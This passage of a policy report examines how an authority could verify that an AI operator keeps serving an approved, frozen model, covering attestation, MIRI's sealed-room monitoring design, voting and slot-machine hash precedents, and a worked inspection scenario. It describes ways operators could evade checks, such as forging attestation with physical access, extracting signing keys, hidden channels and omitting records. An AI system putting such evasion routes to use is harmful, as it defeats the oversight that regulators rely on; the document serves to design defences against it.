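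Baker and colleagues designed their layers for operations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, but the 20 servers in the earlier example contain only 160 GPUs. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might also work for smaller deployments of leading models, but they doubt that sensors or employees would reveal them. They also expect cheats could evade the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but they are poorly suited to finding 20 servers.

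### When the operator can open the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers and cheap off-the-shelf electronics forged attestation for Intel and AMD processors, and for the NVIDIA GPUs that rely on them. SecurityWeek reports that Intel's and AMD's product guarantees do not cover attacks requiring physical access. Intel (2025) stated that the new research did not change its position. According to SC Media, neither company plans to issue a fix.

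This changes nothing for a careless but honest operator, which has no reason to attack its own machines. But an operator with a motive to cheat could produce a valid signature over the registered hash while serving another model. It could falsify the record of safety tests run in its own building in the same way, and the checker's software would accept both.

Re-execution can still expose such an operator if the trusted copy runs somewhere the operator cannot tamper with it. Some designs run the trusted copy in a TEE at the operator's own site, but that TEE would have the same weakness as the server it was checking.

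### Known chips in known places

The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes three things a checker needs: isolation of the running program, attestation of the software, and a verifiable statement of who holds the hardware and how they protect it from tampering. Chip makers supply the first two, and several organisations are now trying to supply the third.

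One approach is to list known chips. An attestation report from an Intel TDX machine includes a certificate with a number that identifies the physical machine. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure research company, explains that Google publishes a registry where anyone can use this number to check whether the machine belongs to Google. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, is building a shared public list that links hardware to verified locations. Members can add entries but can't change or remove them. This description comes from zkVerify (2025), a member company, so it is weak evidence of how carefully the alliance verifies each location.

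An authority could keep a similar list for a freezing rule, with the identity and site of every chip that may serve the approved version. Checkers would then reject reports from unlisted chips, even valid ones. They could also investigate any chip whose identity appeared in reports from more servers than it could run. But the list helps only if someone other than the operator maintains it. If Google served Gemini from its own data centres and also maintained the list of chips there, the list would add little to Google's own assurances.

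Attestation certifies what software is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) adds a location check by tying the attestation report to hardware in a known data centre. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the method as combining two sources of trust, the chip maker and the data centre's operator. It also notes that Intel has announced its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, to address physical attacks.

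This suits a customer who rents machines from a reputable cloud company and worries about an impostor. It is less helpful for a freezing rule when the AI company owns the data centre, because the company being inspected is then also the second source of trust.

Third-party hosting avoids this problem. The authority could require attested servers to be in a building run by a company with no stake in the result, as Imamura recommends for the machines that run safety tests. Many AI companies already rent their servers, but the authority would have to check whether the hosting company is also an investor or a major supplier. An operator with its own data centres is unlikely to move its whole service, but it could keep the trusted copy for re-execution with a neutral host. Rival states would find it harder to agree on a host.

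Seals and guards are the remaining option if the servers stay where they are. Baker and colleagues suggest enclosures that reveal tampering, with regular inspections of a random sample. They also suggest cameras that inspectors check on site, as the IAEA does. Data centres already use security cameras, so the added cost should be modest.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that seals can withstand tampering by a highly capable state any time soon. Cankaya's design uses seals only as an extra precaution and relies on continuous physical monitoring of the site by cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds.

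### The MIRI design

Cankaya assumes that two hostile states are checking each other and that neither accepts the other's chips. He argues that researchers should largely give up trying to build a processor that both would trust. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own devices, and the devices check one another.

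The system records traffic continuously and examines a small sample later:

1. The servers form groups of perhaps a few hundred chips. All requests and answers enter and leave each group through one monitored connection.
2. A network tap on this connection hashes every packet. It is a simple device with no software that an attacker could alter, and it sends out only the hashes.
3. An optical splitter copies the hashes to both sides. The operator recalculates them from its own record of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
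4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each group of hashes contains.
5. Later, the checker picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching records into a sealed room in its own data centre.
6. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the checker and one by a third party, each confirm that the records match the hashes. They then re-execute the answers and check that the model is an approved one.
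7. If all three agree, the room releases a short result to both sides, by default nothing more than the hashes that it checked.

A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, counts as a failed check. If a recalculated answer differs from the recorded one, an investigation follows. If the three sets of computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room, and someone has to find the cause. A malicious device could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

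The sealed room can use ordinary GPUs that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives them the inputs and the approved weights but withholds the answer that the operator recorded, so a compromised GPU could not fake a match. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components and the enclosures. The splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope.

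A freezing rule is one of the easier rules for this system to check. Cankaya notes that deciding whether a deployed system is on an approved list is unambiguous, whereas deciding whether people use it for a forbidden purpose requires judgment. Under a freezing rule, a service's approved list could contain a single version.

Cankaya also describes memory challenges, which could help with the server inspections above. A device requests randomly chosen data that a server should be holding in memory and measures how quickly the data arrives. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. To show that no second model is present, the checker fills the whole memory with random data and then challenges it. This takes tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if the check includes their disks. However, Cankaya knows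 of no experiment that has used timing over a network to tell one server's main memory from another's.

### What the design assumes and what is missing

The design relies on guards or sensors to watch the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters. It assumes that the servers can communicate only through the tapped connection, and that the recorded activity can account for almost all the traffic leaving them. The operator must also meet the conditions for bit-exact reruns so that the sealed room can reproduce each answer.

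Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels, such as faint radio signals or signals on the power lines, below a few kilobits per second, but does not expect to block them all. That limit would make it hard to run undeclared work at a useful scale. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the checker's own devices handle the weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may be as small as three server racks, so protecting it this strictly is more practical than doing the same for a whole data centre.

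The design also assumes that both sides want to avoid getting caught. A state that no longer cared could expel the inspectors, and the system would at best reveal that it had done so. Repeated random checks strongly deter a state that still wants to appear compliant, because one failed check can expose it.

Nobody has built the complete system, and some of its parts do not exist yet:

- Cankaya knows of no commercial network tap that hashes traffic at full speed with logic this simple.
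- The filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic exists only as a programmed network switch. Cankaya wants a version fixed in hardware, which nobody has made.
- Enclosures and power-line filters for secret facilities are expensive, and companies make them in small numbers, partly by hand.
- Cankaya's emulator, which would reproduce the answers on trusted processors, is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

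The paper also leaves open how to securely install and power the taps and the sealed room. It sets a cost target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. The cost of the taps depends on how much unrelated traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, so that no device controlled by the checker would handle the weights. Cankaya calculates that at the speed of zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof succeeded, the checker could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rule. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs if proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, as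 zkLLM's tests suggested.

The two sides would also need to agree on how to handle mismatches, since a faulty chip and a deliberate violation can look the same at first. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction would make cheating low-risk, while treating every malfunction as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya recommends testing extensively beforehand to learn how often honest systems fail, then having the operator disclose more and more, in agreed steps, until the cause is clear.

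Even a complete and reliable version would cover only the sites where the two sides had installed it, so the search for undeclared data centres would still be needed.

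## Writing a freezing rule that can be checked

A freezing rule has to specify which checks an operator must undergo, how often, and what happens after a failure. Regulators have already settled these questions for voting machines and slot machines, where they also need to know that the software in use matches the version they approved.

### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* describes how the agency ties each voting system to its certified version. An independent laboratory accredited by the agency compiles the software, so nobody has to rely on the manufacturer's account of what went into it. The laboratory wipes a computer, installs the tools that turn source code into a program, and hashes the installation. It then adds the source code it has reviewed, compiles the program that the voting machines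 will run, and hashes that too. The manufacturer may watch the process. Before certification, the laboratory deposits the source code, the finished program and the hashes with the agency, which keeps them as the reference copy. Election officials call these values trusted or "golden" hashes, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation*. The hashes need not be secret, and the Election Assistance Commission's *Attachment C Trusted Build* (2025) lists SHA-256 values for one system's installation files.

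In September 2025 the Election Assistance Commission helped Cochise County, Arizona, check its election equipment. According to its *Hash Verification Project Report* (2026), county staff ran the checks while two federal specialists watched and recorded the results. For the scanners and ballot-marking devices, the staff copied the software onto approved USB drives and hashed it on a separate laptop. They checked the workstation that manages elections, all four central scanners, all 23 polling-place scanners and seven randomly chosen ballot-marking devices. All 35 matched. The manufacturer, ES&S, trained the staff but did not handle the machines.

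Other checks have gone badly when the manufacturer was in charge. *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes a manufacturer's tool that reported a match even when the user had given it nothing to compare with. The tool also compared machines with the software first installed on them instead of the authorised reference, and the manufacturer insisted on running the check itself. In Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem*, a state election office tells the vendor ES&S that if the technician who installed the software also checks it, the check no longer serves one of its main purposes, which is to keep the vendor honest. The federal manual requires laboratories to test the manufacturer's checking tools during certification.

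Someone who replaces the vote-counting software can also replace the software that reports its hash, so a working tool can still give a false answer. VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* describes a remedy similar to remote attestation. A security chip in the voting machine signs the software's hash and the time, and the machine displays the result as a QR code that an outsider can check on a website. VotingWorks makes the machines and also issues the certificates, so the outsider still has to trust the manufacturer.

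An unauthorised change to a certified voting system voids its certificate. When the Election Assistance Commission suspects a violation, it investigates, and if it finds one, it sends the manufacturer a notice of what to correct. The system stays certified until the Commission reaches a final decision. If the Commission decertifies the system, it removes it from its list of certified systems and notifies state and local officials. The Commission's *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* cautions that a hash mismatch is not always malicious, but advises officials not to install software that fails the check.

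The agency reviews machines in the field only by invitation or with permission from state or local officials, and Cochise County volunteered. An AI operator that was breaking the rule would be unlikely to volunteer, so the authority should make inspections a condition of approval.

### Slot machines

Nevada's gambling regulators have stronger powers. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.305* (2020), the Nevada Gaming Control Board keeps the list of approved machines, anyone who operates an unapproved one faces disciplinary action, and the Board can order a casino to remove a machine whose approval it has revoked. The Board's *Hash Verifier* lets licensed businesses hash a program and look it up in a database of approved programs, which the Board tries to update weekly. According to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), the Board may inspect every machine and charges manufacturers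 for inspecting machines and modifications.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a slot machine to verify its programs whenever it powers up and, if the check fails, to become unplayable until an operator intervenes. Games that run from a central server resemble an AI service more closely. The server must check its programs at least every 24 hours and on demand, block any program that fails, and keep the results for at least 90 days. The system must also require at least two people to be present for administrator access.

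For checks on demand, the machine must support the hash function SHA-1 and a keyed version of it. Using a new key for each check works like the challenge in remote attestation. An AI authority should also require a new key for each check, but with a stronger hash, because in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 value. A dishonest developer could, in principle, use this weakness to prepare two models with the same hash and submit the safer one for approval.

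Both precedents rely on access that an AI authority would lack if the weights were secret. The voting agency holds the source code, and Nevada's regulators can have two working machines sent to their laboratory and take them apart. The AI authority would hold only a hash of the weights, so it would have to rely on attested tests and attested servers instead.

### What the EU's AI Act asks

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider must have such a system assessed before release. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

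A provider could therefore retrain a system every week within a documented plan and never need a new assessment, although each update would break a rule that freezes the weights. The Act does not require the provider to keep the weights unchanged or register their hash, but it does require a registered high-risk system to have a trade name and any further unambiguous reference that makes it traceable. A provider could include the hash in that reference, which would at least let the authorities see that something had changed and ask whether the change was substantial.

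Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots, when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code. This wording could plausibly cover an attested test on secret weights. It is harder to read as permission for daily checks of every server, so a freezing rule would need its own legal basis for those checks.

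### What the rule covers

Nevada decides which changes to gambling games need approval based on their effect. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) covers software that affects the result of a wager, but excludes graphics and sound unless players need them to understand the game. The same test could determine which parts of an AI service a freezing rule covers.

| Part of the service | What the operator must do before a change |
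|---|---|
| Weights, adapters and their scale, tokenizer, conversation template | Obtain a new approval |
| System prompt, sampling settings, safety filters | Register the new hash and give the authority a chance to object |
| Serving code, compiler, firmware | Register the new measurement, with an auditor's confirmation that the software cannot replace the weights |
| Page design, accounts, billing | Nothing |

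The treatment of the prompt is a compromise. Prompts matter, as the line Anthropic added in Claude Code showed, but operators often need to correct a bad instruction within hours, and full approval would take much longer.

The authority should keep the register itself, including entries for retired versions, as the voting agency does. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *NOC 26-01 EOL Certification Review* (2026), the agency withdraws certification from end-of-life systems but leaves the historical records public. An investigator with an old answer can then find out which version was valid when the answer was given. Weekly updates like Nevada's would be too slow for withdrawals, because an operator could keep serving a withdrawn version for days without failing a check.

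The rule also has to say which conversions of the weights it permits. The Election Assistance Commission separates minor changes to voting systems from modifications. One mark of a minor software change is that a laboratory can review it in less than about 100 hours. The laboratory must agree that the change is minor, and the agency must approve it in writing before the manufacturer makes it. If the laboratory disagrees, the new parts and the parts they affect are tested as a modification.

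Splitting an AI model's weights among more files would be a minor change, since a hash of the tensors shows that the numbers are the same. Quantisation should count as a modification, so the authority would repeat the safety tests and give the quantised copy its own entry.

### Urgent fixes

Suppose someone discovers a flaw in the serving software that lets attackers read users' conversations. The operator has to repair it the same day, but every customer program that checks attestation reports will reject the repaired software because its measurement has changed. The authority therefore needs staff on call who can sign a temporary entry in the register.

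Nevada has a workable procedure for emergency changes. The Board's chair can orally approve a modification needed to prevent cheating or malfunction, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to submit a written request. An AI authority could require the operator to submit the source code for audit within the same period, and let the temporary entry expire if the operator does not. The hash of the weights would stay the same throughout, so a checker could confirm that the operator had not used the emergency to introduce a new model.

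A dangerous flaw in the weights is harder to handle, because the rule would keep the flawed weights in use. The operator can respond quickly without a new approval by returning to an earlier approved version or switching off the affected feature. The authority should therefore keep at least one earlier version approved as a fallback, unless that version has the same flaw.

If neither response is enough, the authority could borrow from the voting agency's emergency waiver. A manufacturer has to request the waiver at least five days before an election, with the support of the state's chief election official, and show that officials cannot use the system without the change. The manufacturer must complete as much testing as time allows and may not describe the modified system as certified. The waiver expires 60 days after the election, and the manufacturer still has to submit the system for full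 testing.

An AI operator with an emergency waiver would register the new weights before loading them and finish the tests later. The waiver would expire on a fixed date. The authority should publish every waiver and limit how many it grants. Otherwise, an operator could keep releasing better models by calling them emergency repairs.

### How often to check, and how long to keep records

A server should produce an attestation report whenever it starts and whenever a customer's software opens a new connection. The authority should also send each server a challenge at an unpredictable time every day. The daily challenge matches Nevada's 24-hour interval and would expose a server that had restarted with the wrong model.

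For re-execution, the rule should specify the smallest share of unapproved answers worth catching and set the number of checks accordingly. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires roughly three divided by that share, and more if a check can miss an unapproved answer. A rule that only required "regular sampling" would let a weak authority check ten answers a year.

Re-execution also requires the operator to store what users wrote, which creates a privacy problem. A service handling 50 million conversations a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, would store 1.2 terabytes a day at four bytes per token, which is cheap. But the records may contain medical questions, business plans and confessions. Deleting them after a few days would protect users, but the authority could then no longer rerun those answers if an alarm were raised later.

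A reasonable compromise would be to draw the sample the next morning and keep the other records encrypted for 90 days. The trusted copy should do the decryption, so that no one at the authority or the operator reads the conversations during a check. This limits only new exposure, because the operator already had the text when it answered.

### Inspectors' access

Inspectors need access at short notice to every site that serves the approved version, including rented ones. The rule should also let them connect the same way customers do, read the serving code, and compare the list of servers with purchase and billing records. The inspectors' devices should stay on site afterwards, or leave only after the operator has confirmed that they hold no weights.

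The operator's staff may type the commands, as the county's staff did in Cochise, but the authority should choose the machines and supply the reference values. Before each inspection, it should also test the checking tool on a deliberately altered model. Such a test would have exposed the voting tool that reported a match when it had nothing to compare. The operator can pay the fees, as in Nevada, as long as the authority sets them.

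### When a hash does not match

If 2,000 servers each report once a day, the authority receives 730,000 reports a year. Even if only one in 100,000 shows a mismatch because of an honest mistake, there will be about seven such mismatches a year, so the rule needs a procedure for handling them.

The two precedents suggest treating the server and the approval separately. A slot machine that fails its check stops immediately, whereas a voting system keeps its certificate during an investigation. Like the slot machine, an AI server with the wrong hash should stop answering users at once. This causes little disruption, since one server is a small part of a large fleet. Suspending the approval would shut down the whole service, so the authority should wait for evidence that the fault was deliberate or widespread.

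The operator would preserve the server's disk and logs and report the mismatch within a fixed period. Nevada gives manufacturers three business days to report that an approved machine no longer complies. The authority would then look up the unexpected hash. If it belongs to an earlier approved version, the operator probably loaded the wrong version by mistake. A hash that is not in the register is more serious. Repeated failure to preserve logs should count against the operator even if nobody can show what the server was running.

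Nevada's procedure is the better one to follow for a deliberate violation. The chair can revoke approval with written reasons, and the revocation stays in force while the manufacturer seeks a review. The manufacturer can then take the case to a hearing before the Gaming Commission, and after that to court. An AI operator should have the same rights, because a false accusation could cost it far more than a failed slot machine costs a casino.

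### A 600-gigabyte model on 2,000 servers

Suppose a company wants to serve a model with 300 billion weights, which take up 600 gigabytes at two bytes each. It has 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, all able to run in confidential mode, and 400 of them will use an 8-bit copy of 300 gigabytes. Its service handles the 50 million conversations a day described above.

The company packages the main version and builds its Merkle tree. The version has about 146 million 4 KB blocks, and the tree adds 4.7 gigabytes. Judging by Tinfoil's measurements, this takes about 15 minutes. An attested program then makes the 8-bit copy and signs the hashes of both versions, and the company builds a second tree for the copy.

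Next, the authority sends its secret questions to a test program on one of the company's servers, which a neutral host rents for the purpose. The program runs the full suite on each version. The signed records link the two root hashes to their scores, and the authority adds both hashes to its register. On the day of release, it collects a baseline of answers from the public interface while the servers report the registered hashes.

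Each server starts with a registered root hash in its measured boot settings. If it reads 10 gigabytes a second from its drives, loading the main version takes a minute, or just under two minutes with block-by-block verification. After that, the authority sends the fleet a challenge every 43 seconds on average and reruns 300 randomly chosen answers a day. Scaling up Cankaya's estimate in proportion suggests that the reruns would need at least nine ordinary CPUs, if his emulator supported this model.

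On day 40, a server reports an unregistered combination of settings and weights, and the gateway stops sending it requests. The logs show that a technician replaced a drive at 2:10 a.m. and restored last quarter's version. The gateway let the server back in because it was checking reports only once a day. The server had handled about 7,600 conversations by the time the authority's challenge reached it at 9:30.

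The company blames the technician's mistake, and the authority tests this by rerunning 60 of those conversations on last quarter's version, which is still in the register. All 60 answers match. If more than about 5% of the answers had come from any other model, at least one of the 60 would probably have failed to match. The authority records the fault as an honest mistake, and the company changes the gateway to require a fresh report after every restart.

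On day 120, the company has to repair its serving software. The authority signs a temporary entry for the new measurement and accepts both the old and new measurements for two weeks while the company installs the repair on all its servers. The company submits the source code on day 130, and an auditor confirms that the new software still cannot replace the weights.

Now suppose the company has extracted a signing key from a processor and uses it to forge reports for one server, which runs an unapproved model. That server produces 0.05% of all answers. If its answers appear in the daily records and each rerun is decisive, the authority has about a 14% chance of catching one on any day and about a 99% chance within 30 days.

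The company could instead leave these conversations out of the records. They would be too small a share of the total to stand out in the billing figures, so only receipts would reveal the omission. If 1% of that server's 25,000 daily conversations came from customers whose software checked that their answers were on the published list, those checks would find 250 missing on the first day. This test would not catch a company that picked only users whose software never checked.

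The evidence therefore has to grow with the reason for distrust.

| | Careless but honest operator | Operator with a motive to cheat | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Signed manifest, a hash at every load, change logs, occasional spot checks | Attested tests and servers, reruns of random answers on a protected copy, receipts, surprise inspections, chip and billing records | Monitored connections, reruns in a sealed room, guarded sites, chip counts, intelligence |
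| Who must be trusted | The operator's staff and hashing software | Chip maker, code auditors, the neutral host of the trusted copy | Each side's own devices and guards, plus simple parts that both sides can examine |
| What the checker sees of the weights | Hashes only | Hashes, test scores and the results of reruns | Hashes and short results; the checker's device handles the weights inside the sealed room |
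| What could still be missed | A dishonest employee, or a server missing from the list | Physical attacks on chips, a model for a few selected users, a hidden site | An undeclared data centre, hidden channels, a model used rarely |

An authority could introduce the measures for an honest operator almost immediately, because tools for signing and hashing models already exist. The measures for an operator that might cheat require large developers to rebuild their serving software around attestation, so the authority would have to give them time. It could start with the trusted copy and the daily reruns, which leave most of the service unchanged. Two rival states could agree on chip counts and site visits now, but they would have to wait for the monitored connections and sealed rooms.
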